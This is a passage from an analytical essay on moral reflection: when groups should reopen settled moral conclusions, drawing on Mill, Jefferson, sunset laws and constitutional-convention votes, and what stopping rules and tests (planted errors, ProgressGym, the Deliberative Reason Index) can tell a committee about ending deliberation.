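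Stocker applies the example of Aristotle to the Long Reflection itself. If Aristotle defended slavery because his society depended on it, the philosophers taking part might defend whatever their own society depended on. Suppose humanity had created and destroyed vast numbers of conscious AI systems to make that society possible. Its philosophers would then have a strong motive to conclude that such systems do not matter.

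He also doubts that there is a single best answer, since some good ways of living exclude others. This weakens the proposal less than he thinks, because MacAskill already allows for a compromise, and people whose values are not fully defined can still discover that some plans are bad by all their standards. But it does weaken the case for waiting thousands of years, much of which rests on the hope that people's views will converge.

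Lukas Gloor, whom MichaelA quotes, criticises a simple version of the option value argument, which says that we should make sure humanity survives and leave moral philosophy to our descendants, who will know more. Gloor answers that this protects us mainly in futures where careful, compassionate people are in control, which need it least. Most of the suffering he fears would come from events that become irreversible before anybody reflects. He still gives option value some weight, but thinks people who rely on it have to make it likely that their descendants will be able to use the options.

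### A shorter and narrower delay

These objections are strongest against a strict sequence in which humanity first becomes safe, then thinks, and then acts. *Long reflection*, an encyclopedia entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that reducing extinction risk often conflicts with keeping moral options open, so treating them as separate stages may be a mistake.

These objections are weaker against delaying a few particular decisions. Hanson himself accepts that people might slow change in limited areas, for limited times, to think about especially important choices. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* proposes letting moral inquiry continue alongside economic growth and the settlement of space, though settling space may be hard to undo. Forethought's *Better Futures*, a series of essays by MacAskill and his colleagues, lists explicitly temporary commitments as one way to keep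 options open, such as an agreement between governments not to claim other star systems for 30 years. An agreement like that would be much less demanding than 10,000 years of debate, but it would also leave much less time for reflection, and each party will want to know what its rivals are preparing to do when it ends.

Any delay leaves some present practice in place, and a group has to decide which one. If people postpone a decision about factory farming for 50 years, keep farming as before, and then conclude that it was a grave wrong, the animals farmed in those years will have suffered because of the delay. MacAskill suggests dealing with poverty and other particularly bad present problems on the way to the long reflection, which would reduce this harm. But people must first agree on which problems are bad enough to deal with now, and they have postponed deciding whether factory farming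 is one of them.

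## When should a settled moral conclusion be reopened?

A group may settle on a bad conclusion even if it commits itself slowly, and its members usually stop looking for the mistake afterward. They can guard against this by agreeing in advance when they will reexamine the conclusion. The classic arguments for doing so are much older than the experiments on groups.

### Mill on unchallenged beliefs

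Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that we may rely on an opinion only because people have been free to attack it and have failed to refute it. Some people want to exempt a doctrine from challenge because it is beyond doubt, but Mill replied that they are merely "certain that it is certain". He thought even Newton's physics would deserve less trust if nobody could question it. Physicists did question it, and Einstein showed that Newton's laws are only approximately true.

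Mill argued that even a true belief becomes a "dead dogma" if nobody challenges it, because people first forget the reasons for it and then much of its meaning. His example was the Christians of his day, who sincerely said that the poor are blessed but in practice followed the customs of their nation and class. He added that people easily give up beliefs held this way when someone argues against them. If he was right, people who know that slavery is wrong but have forgotten why might accept it in some new form.

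Mill's argument rests on history and observation, and it is hard to tell how much of the half-heartedness he saw came from a lack of opponents. Some of it may have come from how hard it is to love one's neighbour. His argument also doesn't show that a group needs scheduled reviews, since people can be free to object at any time without the group ever voting again. Mill expected the number of undisputed doctrines to grow as humanity improved, and he mostly welcomed this. He only wanted teachers to replace the missing opponents with some exercise that would make the difficulties feel real to a learner. A review could serve this purpose if the participants had to argue the case afresh.

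### Jefferson's 19 years

In *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to James Madison* (1789), Jefferson argued that laws should expire automatically after 19 years. He held that the earth belongs to the living, so one generation cannot bind the next. He calculated from a mortality table that half the adults alive at any moment would be dead in 18 years and eight months, which he rounded to 19 years. After that, most of the people who could have agreed to a law are dead.

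He also explained why a power of repeal isn't enough. Somebody has to act to repeal a law, but the people cannot assemble themselves, they are unequally represented, and factions and bribery get in the way. A law can therefore stay in force even when it could no longer pass. An ethics committee may likewise keep a policy that none of its current members would have adopted, simply because nobody puts it on the agenda.

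Madison replied that the obstacles that make a bad law hard to repeal would also make a good law hard to renew in time (reprinted in lamescholar's 2024 blog post *Jefferson and Madison on the right of succeeding generations*). Property rights would lapse, people would fight over the new terms, and property would lose value as the expiry date approached. A witness raised a similar worry before a Canadian parliamentary committee, saying that few companies would invest for the long term under a trade agreement with a sunset clause (openparliament.ca). Madison preferred to infer consent from people's silence, but silence is poor evidence of consent from people who cannot safely object, such as the slaves he and Jefferson owned.

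Jefferson's argument is about authority, so it would require people to reopen even a law that everyone knew was right. That makes it a better argument about constitutions than about moral conclusions. A moral realist would say that slavery doesn't become permissible when the generation that abolished it dies. In a later letter, Jefferson asked for something milder, "a solemn opportunity" to revise the constitution every 19 or 20 years.

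### Dates, triggers and expiry

Groups that want to re-examine their conclusions can use one of three rules, or combine them.

| Rule | What starts the review | What happens if nobody acts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed date | The calendar | The conclusion stands | There may be nothing new to consider, or the date may come too late |
| Trigger | New evidence, or an event named in advance | The conclusion stands | Somebody has to notice the evidence and admit that it counts |
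| Expiry unless renewed | An approaching end date | The conclusion lapses | A good conclusion can lapse through delay or obstruction |

Reopening a conclusion only when something triggers a review, such as new evidence, wastes the least effort. The arrival of DNA testing, for example, gave lawyers a reason to reconsider double jeopardy. But the people who hold a conclusion usually decide what counts as evidence against it, and a slave owner who ignores the testimony of slaves will never see a reason for review. Interested parties can also trigger needless reviews by manufacturing doubt. Underhill and Ayres (2022) describe how temporary laws multiplied during the COVID-19 pandemic. Some were to end on a stated day, while others were to last "during the national emergency", and officials who want to keep their emergency powers can be slow to acknowledge that the emergency is over. A group can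 avoid this by also setting a date by which a review must happen, even if nothing has triggered one.

If the review date is fixed, nobody has to ask for a review, so a member with doubts doesn't have to reveal them to get the question onto the agenda. An expiry date also removes the need for a vote to repeal. In 1994, the US Congress banned many semi-automatic weapons for ten years, and the ban ended in 2004 because Congress did not renew it. Whether someone thinks expiry worked well in that case will depend on what they think of the ban.

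### What voters do when asked to look again

Some US states hold votes much like the ones Jefferson asked for. Michigan's constitution requires one every 16 years on whether to call a convention to revise it. Voters said no in 1978 and 1994, and again in 2010, when 66.6% voted against it, according to The Arab American News' *Two statewide proposals head to Michigan's November ballot* (2026). They said no again in November 2026, with 75.6% against in an early count of 16% of the votes, according to WKAR's *Michigan voters reject constitutional convention, approve campaign finance restrictions* (2026). New York holds such a vote every 20 years and Alaska every ten. New York's voters said no in 2017, and Alaska's did in 2022.

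Many opponents argued that a convention was dangerous, so these refusals don't show that voters re-examined their constitutions and found them sound. Newsday's *Constitutional convention voted down* reports that unions, environmental groups and Planned Parenthood in New York warned that wealthy interests could use a convention to undermine existing rights. AP's *Alaska voters reject constitutional convention* reports that some supporters in Alaska hoped for abortion restrictions they couldn't get through the legislature, and that one opposing group reported raising over $4.5 million. A convention puts every part of a constitution at risk, so a voter who wants one change may still vote against it because she has more to lose than to gain. An ethics committee can avoid this problem by reviewing one conclusion at a time.

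The vote-counting rule also matters. To call a constitutional convention, Michigan once required a majority of everyone who voted in the election, so skipping the question had the same effect as voting no. According to CBS News' *Michigan voters to decide on state constitutional convention* (2026), a voter initiative changed this in 1960, and in April 1961 voters approved the convention that wrote the present constitution.

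A poll from October 2026 gives a little evidence for Jefferson's idea of generations. In CBS News' *Michigan voters oppose constitutional convention by nearly 2 to 1*, 26% of likely voters favoured a convention and 51% opposed it. Support was 45% among those aged 18 to 29, none of whom was old enough to vote on the question in 2010. This is only one poll, and even in that group supporters fell short of a majority.

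### What happens when laws expire

In 1976, Colorado became the first US state to pass a general sunset law, which closes government agencies unless the legislature renews them. About three dozen states followed within a few years, but several later suspended or repealed their laws, partly because legislators thought the reviews weren't worth the time and money.

In *Sunset Provisions in National Security Legislation*, Lauenroth (2025) makes a stronger case for expiry. Lauenroth argues that having to keep renewing Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets US agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad, has made Congress deliberate. Congress set no end date when it authorised military force in 2001 and 2002, and Lauenroth thinks one would almost certainly have led to a narrower authorisation for counterterrorism. That may be right, but a few cases can't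 establish it, because Congress might have renewed the authorisations unchanged.

The 2006 renewal of the Voting Rights Act shows that a serious review can leave the part most open to attack unchanged. In 1965, Congress introduced a temporary requirement that places with a record of racial discrimination get federal approval before changing their voting rules. It renewed the requirement four times, the last time in 2006 after long hearings, but kept using data from the 1960s and 1970s to decide which places needed approval. The Supreme Court struck down the formula for that reason in 2013, although defenders of the Act thought the hearings had shown plenty of continuing discrimination.

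These cases show that expiry reliably puts a question on the agenda, which is only part of the purpose of a review. They don't show whether expiry leads to better moral conclusions.

### Expiry dates for the long-term future

MacAskill proposes expiry clauses for agreements that advanced AI could otherwise make permanent. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), he suggests that every major new law or institution should need reauthorisation after, say, 20 years. The period could also depend on how much computation people and AI systems have done, which would make sense if AI did centuries' worth of thinking in a few years. He finds the idea most compelling for questions that nobody yet knows enough to decide well, such as what rights AI systems should have and who may use resources in space.

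MacAskill's main precedent for temporary agreements is Intelsat, the project that built the first global network of communications satellites. It began in the 1960s under interim agreements. Negotiations over permanent agreements started five years later, and the new terms took effect four years after that. MacAskill says the temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. An expiry date can therefore help countries reach an agreement, as well as letting them reverse it later. He warns, however, that many of the ideas in his essay may turn out to be misguided.

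Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), by Fin Moorhouse, gives the best reason for making some agreements last. Suppose two great powers each have an even chance of ending up with 10,000 units of resources or with one. If each power values every tenfold increase equally, the gamble is worth the same to it as a guaranteed 100 units, so both would much prefer a deal that gives them 5,000 each. They have to make that deal before they know who will win, because afterwards the winner has no reason to share. If the deal expires, the stronger party can demand better terms at renewal. Expecting this, both sides may start competing for a stronger position before it expires, and the deal may collapse early.

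Moorhouse also suggests letting a future AI model that the parties agree on void a deal if it was unwise given what they could have known at the time. Regret over how the deal turned out would not be enough. An ethics committee could similarly reopen a conclusion when someone finds a flaw in the reasoning behind it, but not merely because a member now finds it inconvenient.

### When does another review help?

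A small model, invented for this report, shows when a review is likely to do more good than harm. Let p be the probability that a conclusion is right. A review corrects a wrong conclusion with probability d and overturns a right one with probability e. After the review, the probability that the conclusion is right is

p′ = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)d

Suppose a moral conclusion has probability p of being right. If it is wrong, a review has probability d of correcting it. If it is right, the review has probability e of replacing it with a wrong one. A review makes the conclusion more likely to be right only if (1 − p)d is greater than pe, which means p is below d/(d + e). Repeated reviews with the same d and e move p towards d/(d + e), wherever it starts.

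Suppose d is 0.2 and e is 0.02, so that reviewers are ten times as likely to correct a mistake as to make one. The limit is then 0.2/0.22, or about 0.909. If a conclusion has a 0.70 chance of being right, one review raises it to 0.746. If it has a 0.95 chance, one review lowers it to 0.941, even though the reviewers are fairly good, because there are so few mistakes left for them to find. (The group may still want that review if keeping a wrong conclusion would do about twice as much harm as wrongly dropping a right one.)

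If the same people repeat the same procedure, d will be close to zero, so a review needs something new, such as a sincere opponent or testimony that nobody heard the first time.

Nobody can measure d and e for moral questions, because those questions have no answer key. A realist can read p as the chance that the conclusion is true, and an anti-realist can read it as the chance that the conclusion would survive the searches its holders accept as improvements. On the anti-realist reading, there may be no right conclusion for the model to track if the holders' values don't determine an answer. A committee can still give each file to two separate panels and check how often they disagree. If they disagree often, neither panel should be able to overturn a conclusion alone.

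### Conclusions that should not go to a vote

Some philosophers think certain moral beliefs should not be up for review. In *On Certainty*, Ludwig Wittgenstein compared some of our beliefs to hinges, which must stay put for the door to turn. Nigel Pleasants extended this idea to ethics in 2008, arguing that the wrongness of killing an innocent person who threatens nobody is a basic moral certainty. On his view, people show this certainty in how they live and do not hold it because of arguments. If he is right, a committee that asked for evidence that such killing is wrong would have misunderstood what kind of belief it is.

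The wrongness of slavery is harder to fit into this account, because for most of recorded history people did not treat it as certain, and many were certain of the opposite. The two-error model supports leaving the conclusion alone. If the chance that slavery is wrong is 0.9999, a review with the same d and e is about 1,000 times as likely to introduce a mistake as to correct one. But an Athenian slave owner might have given the same figure for the opposite view. A group therefore has to base p on the scrutiny a conclusion has survived, rather than on how sure its members feel. People condemned slavery after hearing from slaves as well as owners, while its defenders mostly had to disregard what slaves said. This is a reason to treat the certainty that slavery is wrong as the better tested of the two.

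A review can also hurt people whatever its result. When Australia held a national postal survey on same-sex marriage in 2017, 61.6% of respondents supported it. Stefano Verrelli and colleagues found that lesbian, gay and bisexual Australians who had seen more of the campaign against same-sex marriage reported more depression, anxiety and stress. The study cannot show that the campaign caused the distress, since distressed people may notice hostile messages more. But people plausibly suffer when their neighbours debate whether they deserve equal treatment. Madison's worry about property also applies to marriage, because a couple can't plan their lives if their marriage is reviewed every ten years.

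Repeated votes also favour a faction that refuses to give up. If each review has a 0.02 chance of overturning a right conclusion, at least one of 35 reviews is more likely than not to overturn it. Later reviews can restore the conclusion, but with d at 0.2 this takes five reviews on average, or 80 years at Michigan's pace. If the faction uses its one victory to abolish the reviews or to do something irreversible, nobody can restore the conclusion. The chance that the right conclusion survives then falls towards zero as the number of reviews grows, instead of levelling off at 0.909.

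It can be hard to tell a stubborn faction from people who are right before most others agree. Irish voters rejected divorce in 1986, with about 63% against, and accepted it in 1995, with 50.3% in favour. Opponents of divorce could say that its supporters had kept trying until they won once, while supporters could say that the country had corrected a mistake. In 2019, 82% voted to relax the conditions for divorce, so the 1995 result was probably not a fluke. But people may also approve of a change because they have grown used to it.

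### Safer ways to look again

A group could respond to these objections by making a conclusion harder to reverse than to question. Suppose it overturns a conclusion only when two independent panels both vote to do so. With the same d and e for each panel, the combined review overturns a mistaken conclusion with probability 0.04 and a correct one with probability 0.0004.

| Chance of being right | One panel can reverse | Two independent panels must agree |
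|---|---|---|
| Starts at 0.70 | 0.746 after one review | 0.712 after one review |
| Starts at 0.95 | 0.941 after one review | 0.952 after one review |
| Limit after many reviews | 0.909 | 0.990 |

The higher threshold makes it safe to review conclusions that are already reliable, but it corrects doubtful ones more slowly. It also defeats most attempts by a faction to get its way. These benefits disappear if the panels share the same blind spots. Evidence from real cases is limited. Michigan's old way of counting shows that a stricter rule can block a review, but not that blocking it was wise. A strict rule would also have protected slavery as firmly as it now protects abolition, so higher thresholds are safest for conclusions that have already survived a wide search.

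A group can also re-examine its reasons for a protection while keeping it in force. A hospital could ask every few years why it requires patients' consent to research and whether its forms secure that consent. This is close to the substitute for lost opponents that Mill wanted. Patients stay protected during the review, and a faction can't end the requirement by winning a single vote. No experiment described here has tested this approach. Members who know that the review can't change anything may only repeat the old answers, so the group also needs a separate, slower way to change the rule if the reasons turn out to be bad.

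The best direct evidence for using fresh reviewers who do not know the earlier verdict comes from fingerprint matching, though that task has a right answer. In 2006, Itiel Dror and colleagues gave each of five examiners a pair of prints that the examiner had judged a match about five years before. They falsely told the examiners that the prints were a pair the FBI had wrongly matched in a famous case. Four of the five no longer called their pair a match. The study was tiny, but it suggests that experts' beliefs about an earlier verdict can change their own judgment.

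An ethics committee could recheck its decision about a particular patient or policy by giving new reviewers the facts and arguments but not the decision. This can't be done for the wrongness of slavery, because every reviewer already knows what her society concluded, and an AI model trained on that society's writing has been trained on the conclusion too. For questions like that, the committee has to look for reviewers who know the verdict but would lose little by disagreeing with it.

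## When has a group reflected enough to stop?

Scheduled reviews only help a group that has reached a conclusion, and a group that worries enough about settling too early may never reach one, because it can always hear another objection or invite another member. Meanwhile, the old policy stays in force, even if no one in the group still believes in it. A group can prevent this with a stopping rule, which is a condition set in advance for ending its reflection and acting on the result.

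### The reflector who never settles

Lukas Gloor's *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated* describes how one person can get into this position. Every moral view feels a little arbitrary to her, and she worries that she is reasoning about morality in the wrong way. She takes this as a sign that she doesn't know enough yet, so she keeps learning and puts off forming views. But the feeling may never go away unless she gets into the habit of forming views, and without practice it always seems too early to start. Her indecision is a fixed point, since more learning leaves her as undecided as before.

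Gloor contrasts two strategies. An open-minded reflector learns as much as she can without yet favouring any view or forming convictions. A conservative reflector protects some of her existing convictions and reflects on the rest. Most people fall somewhere in between, and he thinks either extreme is unwise for nearly everyone. A completely conservative reflector has already made up her mind and gains nothing by reflecting. A completely open-minded one would never reach an answer, so an open-minded reflector has to become more conservative as she nears the end.

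He doesn't think there is a correct moment for this change. Someone who wants to postpone her convictions until she has reflected under ideal conditions must still decide what those conditions are, including whom to talk to and in what order to hear the arguments. If she trusts herself to make those unfamiliar choices now, he asks, why not trust some of her moral judgements too? The question is fair, but choosing a procedure usually commits her to less than choosing a conclusion, because a decent procedure can correct a bad first guess.

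A commenter on the essay objects that a persuasive argument might always turn up later, and sees no way to hold a conviction except by refusing to hear arguments against it, which would be dangerous. Gloor answers that having a conviction only means being very confident that one won't change one's mind, and that people with convictions sometimes do change their minds. He would leave questions about consciousness open because they are confusing and mostly not urgent. But people have to decide now how much of their lives to devote to others, and he doubts that future discoveries will make that choice much easier. He also suggests that one sign of being ready to decide is the ability to explain rival views well enough to pass for a supporter. A committee could ask its members to meet this test before it votes.

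### Discovering values or creating them

Carlsmith (2021) reaches a similar conclusion in *On the limits of idealized values* by trying to describe a perfect procedure. He supposes that what is valuable for him is whatever ten copies of him would want after a thousand years of thought, with ten more copies checking every step. But he could just as well choose a hundred copies, a billion years, or another layer of checkers. Any process he describes might contain a mistake that a longer one would catch, so he feels as if he is trying to name the largest number.

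This regress affects the definition of a perfect standard. Carlsmith sets aside the questions of which process people should run with limited resources and which they would rather trust than their present judgement. To stop, a committee therefore needs only a procedure that it trusts more than the available alternatives, not a solution to the regress.

Carlsmith concludes that at some point a person has to create her values instead of discovering them. If she always asks what a better-informed version of herself would choose, that version faces the same question with nobody left to consult. He would treat these imagined selves as advisers whose advice she may refuse. When a friend worried that his own idealised self might be like Voldemort, Carlsmith thought the friend was free to reject that self and the process that had produced it. He admits he has not worked out why such a choice isn't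 arbitrary.

A moral realist will reply that this is too lenient. If Aristotle could create his values, he could have made slavery acceptable by deciding that he had thought about it enough. She believes there is a moral truth to find, and that people don't make their latest answer true by ending the search. Gloor grants that under realism, the right time to form convictions is obviously when someone knows enough to see the correct answer. But people can feel that they see the correct answer when they are wrong, so a realist also needs a rule for when to stop. She can act on her best guess and keep her doubts, as a doctor does when treating a patient before the diagnosis is certain.

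An anti-realist can accept part of this reply. Creating one's values does not excuse factual mistakes or contradictions, so Aristotle would still have been wrong about the people he knew as slaves. She needs to create her values only where they remain under-defined after she corrects such mistakes.

### Consensus, stability and deadlines

The most familiar stopping rule is consensus. Everyone can see when a group has reached consensus, but a group whose members have different standards may never reach it. Members who care less about the outcome may also give in to whoever can hold out longest. Agreement can also come too easily, as it did among Cooper and Velásquez's AI agents.

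A group can instead stop when its members' views become stable, which lets it finish even if it would never reach consensus. In a Delphi survey, for example, the organisers can stop once few of the experts' anonymous answers change between rounds. If 40 experts rate a proposal and only two change their ratings in the third round, a fourth round would probably change little, so the organisers can report the remaining disagreement and finish. However, views can also become stable too early, so stable answers show only that continuing with the same procedure is unlikely to change them much.

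A fixed budget, such as six meetings, ensures that the discussion ends. If the group sets it before anyone knows which side will be ahead, nobody can time the ending to favor their side. But the budget doesn't depend on how much the group has left to learn, and a member who likes the existing policy can talk until time runs out.

### Is another round worth it?

A fourth rule is to stop when the drawbacks of another round are likely to outweigh the benefits. Suppose a hospital committee has drafted a policy that would reduce the use of physical restraints on patients with dementia. Its members agree that the draft is better than current practice, but they think further discussion might improve the part about what staff should do when relatives ask for a patient to be restrained.

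Each round of discussion takes a month. The committee members think the first round has a 20% chance of producing a better rule, and that the chance halves after each round that fails. They value a better rule at 100 points, so the expected gains from the first four rounds are 20, 10, 5 and 2.5 points. Each month of delay loses four points, because staff go on restraining patients unnecessarily. The third round's expected gain is slightly more than that loss and the fourth's is less, so the committee should stop after three rounds if it hasn't found a better rule.

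All of these numbers are invented, and real committees would have to estimate them. Some of the estimates are themselves moral judgements.

| Judgement | Value of a better rule | Cost of a month's delay | Most rounds worth holding |
|---|---|---|---|
| The committee's first estimates | 100 | 4 | 3 |
| Relatives' wishes matter twice as much | 200 | 4 | 4 |
| Unnecessary restraint is three times as bad | 100 | 12 | 1 |
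| Distress that a patient soon forgets hardly counts | 100 | 1 | 5 |

Even the 20% is partly a moral judgement, because the members need a standard for what would count as a better rule. A committee with bad values can therefore calculate correctly and still stop too soon. If Athenian slave owners gave the interests of slaves no weight, they would see little to gain from another month of discussing slavery.

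The committee can reduce this problem by letting each member fill in her own numbers. If every member concludes from her numbers that the committee should stop, the decision doesn't depend on which member's values are right. If they reach different conclusions, they can see which moral disagreement is keeping the committee from stopping.

Looking only one round ahead is also a mistake. Suppose the committee could interview former patients, which would take one month to arrange and another to carry out, and would have a 15% chance of leading to a better rule. The plan would gain 15 points and lose eight, but the first month alone would lose four and gain nothing. A committee that judged each month separately would therefore never begin, and should instead compare stopping with whole plans. The simulated reflectors who could change only one sentence at a time got stuck for the same reason.

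### Changing the procedure 30 times

Once a group has stopped, it can test whether it settled on its view too early. The most direct test is to change something that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the cases, the wording of the question or who speaks first, then repeat the procedure and see whether the conclusion changes.

The overturn rate is the share of such changes that would overturn the conclusion. If the rate were 10%, the conclusion would hold through 30 independent changes with probability 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. So if it does hold through all 30, the group can be 95% confident that the overturn rate is below about 10% (more exactly, 9.5%). If one of the 30 changes overturns the conclusion, this upper limit rises to about 15%. Lowering the limit to 1% would take about 300 changes, none of which overturned the conclusion.

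These limits apply only to the kinds of change that the group tried. Thirty new orderings of the cases don't show what would happen if a former patient joined the discussion. The changes also have to be independent. If the 30 are six changes, each made in five nearly identical ways, they may count as only six tests, in which case the limit is 39%.

Repeating a discussion from scratch 30 times would take 30 separate human panels, because a committee remembers its earlier discussions. AI agents can easily repeat a discussion, but runs of the same model can all miss the same considerations.

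A changed conclusion is also ambiguous because the new version of the procedure may have exposed a mistake or introduced one, and the overturn rate doesn't distinguish between the two. If small changes to the procedure overturn the conclusion about half the time, the group's values may not determine an answer to that question, in which case repeating the test will not settle it.

### Planting an error

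A second test is to put a known mistake into the material and see whether the group removes it. For example, an organiser could change a figure in the hospital committee's briefing so that restraints appear to prevent 40 falls a year when the true number is four. Wan and colleagues did something similar with AI agents, and groups that adopted a falsehood early rarely got rid of it.

Software engineers have used planted errors to estimate how many real ones remain. Suppose an organiser plants ten errors, and the committee finds eight of them along with 12 real errors. If real errors are as easy to find as planted ones, the committee has found about 80% of the real ones, so there were about 15 in total and about three remain.

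That assumption is doubtful for moral reflection. An organiser can plant a false figure or an invalid argument, but she can't plant a false moral principle unless she already knows which principles are false. At most, she can break a standard the members accept, for instance by making the draft treat two patients differently for no stated reason. A committee of slave owners might find every planted error of this kind and still see nothing wrong with slavery. The test also involves deceiving the members, so they should agree to it beforehand without knowing where the errors will be. The organiser must correct the errors before anyone acts on the result.

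### Replaying history

*ProgressGym* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) provides tools for testing AI systems on past moral change, much as investors test a trading strategy on past prices before they risk money on it. The researchers collected 38 gigabytes of text from the 13th to the 21st century. For each of the nine centuries, they further trained a small and a large language model on that century's texts. The 18 resulting models stand in for people of those times, and the researchers describe each model's values with 19 numbers based on its answers to a large set of moral questions.

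They set three challenges. In the first, an AI system sees evidence of each century's values in turn and has to keep up with them. In the second, it sees the same evidence but scores higher the closer it comes to later centuries' values. The third is the most relevant to AI systems that spread a premature conclusion, because the researchers also train the simulated people on the AI system's answers, so that each influences the other. The score then depends on how close the people come to later centuries' values.

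Qiu and colleagues designed the challenges to compare methods of training AI systems. A researcher could adapt them to compare stopping rules by starting a reflection procedure from the 18th-century model and checking whether a given rule would end the procedure while the model's answers still condoned slavery.

The scoring assumes that later values are better. That seems right for slavery, but if people in some century adopted a new prejudice, a system that predicted it would gain points. A realist will not accept that a value is more likely to be true because it came later. An anti-realist will want to know whether people at the time would have accepted the change by their own standards, which closeness to later values doesn't measure. The test may also be too easy, because all 18 models began as versions of Llama 3, which was trained on modern text. Their simulations of people in 1750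 may therefore be influenced by how the argument about slavery ended. A model trained only on old texts would allow a fairer test, although most of those texts would still come from people who could write and get published.

### Measuring how well people reason together

The fourth test looks at the quality of a group's reasoning. In *How Deliberation Happens*, Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues (2024) developed the Deliberative Reason Index to measure it. Before and after a discussion, each participant privately says how far she agrees with 20 to 40 statements about the issue and ranks a handful of policies. For every pair of participants, the researchers then calculate the correlation, from −1 to 1, between their views on the statements, and do the same for their rankings. If two people share most of their reasons, they should rank the policies similarly, and if they share few, their rankings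 should differ about as much as their reasons do.

In the version of the formula that Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, gives, the index is

DRI = 1 − 2 × (average gap between a pair's two correlations)

Suppose every pair of people has a correlation of 0.6 on the statements and 0.2 on the policies. The gap is 0.4 and the index is 0.2. If discussion narrows the gap to 0.1, the index rises to 0.8. Two people who disagree about everything can still have a small gap, so a group can score well without consensus.

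Niemeyer and colleagues applied the index to 19 forums, nearly all made up of ordinary citizens, and it rose in 16. The largest rise, from −0.07 to 0.49, came in a jury of 12 people who spent four days discussing a road through the Daintree rainforest in Australia. Campaigners on both sides had divided people who shared many concerns, and after the discussion the jurors' preferences matched those concerns much better. In a Swedish study, the index rose from 0.34 to 0.53 in one group and from 0.43 to 0.67 in another, but fell from 0.40 to 0.28 among people who only filled in the survey twice.

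Forums did best when they began with exercises that built trust, especially when participants worked out their own rules for the discussion. Longer forums did not score higher, which is a reason not to treat time spent as a measure of progress. But all the forums lasted between one and four days, so this doesn't show that a year would be no better than a week.

Flechtner used the index on AI agents, in 1,980 runs with five agents each. In two-thirds of the runs, the agents discussed topics from real citizens' assemblies, 12 in all. In the rest, they only answered the survey twice, without a discussion. The agents' discussions were about as respectful and well argued as human ones on a standard measure. But when the agents had detailed instructions on how to deliberate, the index rose by only about 0.03, compared with 0.10 for people, and it fell on some ethically contested topics, such as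 a Swedish city's policy on begging. The agents also began with about a third as much variety in their views as people did. Newer models may do better than the late-2025 ones in this study, but the result is a reason not to judge a discussion by how respectful and well argued it seems.

In a follow-up, Flechtner gave the agents profiles based on real participants, which made their starting views more varied than those of the human groups. The index still did not improve. The agents came to agree more about the reasons but no more about the policies. The human groups had come to agree more about both, especially the policies. Flechtner takes this to mean that the agents adjusted their reasons to fit their preferences. The evidence is weak because there were only 60 runs, but a human group could look for the same pattern in its own surveys. If its members' reasons changed but their conclusions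 did not, they may have been looking for better arguments for what they already thought.

The index can't show that a conclusion is right, because the conclusion's content doesn't affect the score. People who all think random killing is required, and rank policies accordingly, would get a perfect score. A group of identical agents would too, which is why Flechtner measures variety separately. The index can also rise because people leave. In one Australian forum on climate change, the firmest sceptics walked out once they realised their views would not prevail, and Niemeyer and colleagues report that the group's score then improved. Finally, researchers choose the survey statements, so a group will not lose points for ignoring a consideration the survey leaves out.

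### Acting while people still disagree

A group can meet its stopping rule and still be divided. It can then hedge by giving each moral view influence according to how plausible the group finds it. The simplest method multiplies the probability of each view by how much is at stake if that view is true. This favours views on which the stakes are enormous. If a group gives 99% probability to a view on which 100 points are at stake, and 1% to a rival on which 10,000 points are at stake, the rival outweighs the first view by 100 points to 99, and the group acts on the rival.

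A moral parliament avoids this by giving each view seats in proportion to its plausibility and letting imaginary delegates bargain. Gloor thinks such a parliament is only an improvised way for anti-realists to deal with indecision, since there may be no fact they are uncertain about. Carlsmith points out that someone must also choose the parliament's voting rules, which involves values too.

A second option is to act only on conclusions that all the views share. People who can't agree on a complete moral theory can still agree not to torture cats. Carlsmith expects nearly all the people he might become after further reflection to agree on such things, however much they differ otherwise. But the views may share few conclusions, and existing policy continues on everything else. For example, a group of slave owners and abolitionists could agree to feed slaves better and still leave slavery in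 place.

The third option is to decide by vote and publish a minority report, which preserves the losing argument for people who might later need it. In 1896, the US Supreme Court upheld racial segregation on trains. Justice John Marshall Harlan alone dissented, and 58 years later the court unanimously rejected segregation in public schools. His dissent gave later opponents of segregation an argument to cite, though we can't tell from one case how much it contributed. Harlan's own views also needed more reflection, since his dissent included a contemptuous passage about Chinese people. A minority report does little for the people who live under the decision in the meantime. It combines well with hedging or a reversible policy.

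### Who may declare reflection finished?

A majority gains by ending a discussion while it is ahead, and a minority gains by prolonging it. The chair may want to end it simply to go home. People who suffer under the present policy often have the strongest reason to want a quick decision, but they may not be present.

Niemeyer and colleagues found signs that on complex issues, groups with more direct power over a decision reasoned less well. They suspect that members with power start manoeuvring to win. If so, the people who will vote should not control when the vote happens. A committee could adopt its stopping rule at the first meeting and ask someone without a vote to say when the group has met it. People affected by the decision could win one extension by raising a consideration the committee has not discussed. Nobody seems to have tested this arrangement, and the committee would need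 to limit the number of extensions so that opponents could not delay the decision forever.

An AI system could help by listing unanswered objections. But it should not declare reflection finished if it supplied many of the arguments, because it would then be judging its own work. Flechtner argues more generally that people should use language models as tools on such questions and keep the authority to judge for themselves.

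Carlsmith holds that the choice of when to stop reflecting belongs to the individual, and that none of her imagined selves can make it for her. This doesn't carry over easily to a group. A person who decides she has thought enough about how to live mostly affects herself, but a hospital committee that decides it has thought enough about the use of restraints affects patients who never took part in the discussion. The committee can claim the authority to end its own discussion and act, since somebody has to, but it has no comparable claim to decide that the patients or a later committee must stop thinking about the question.
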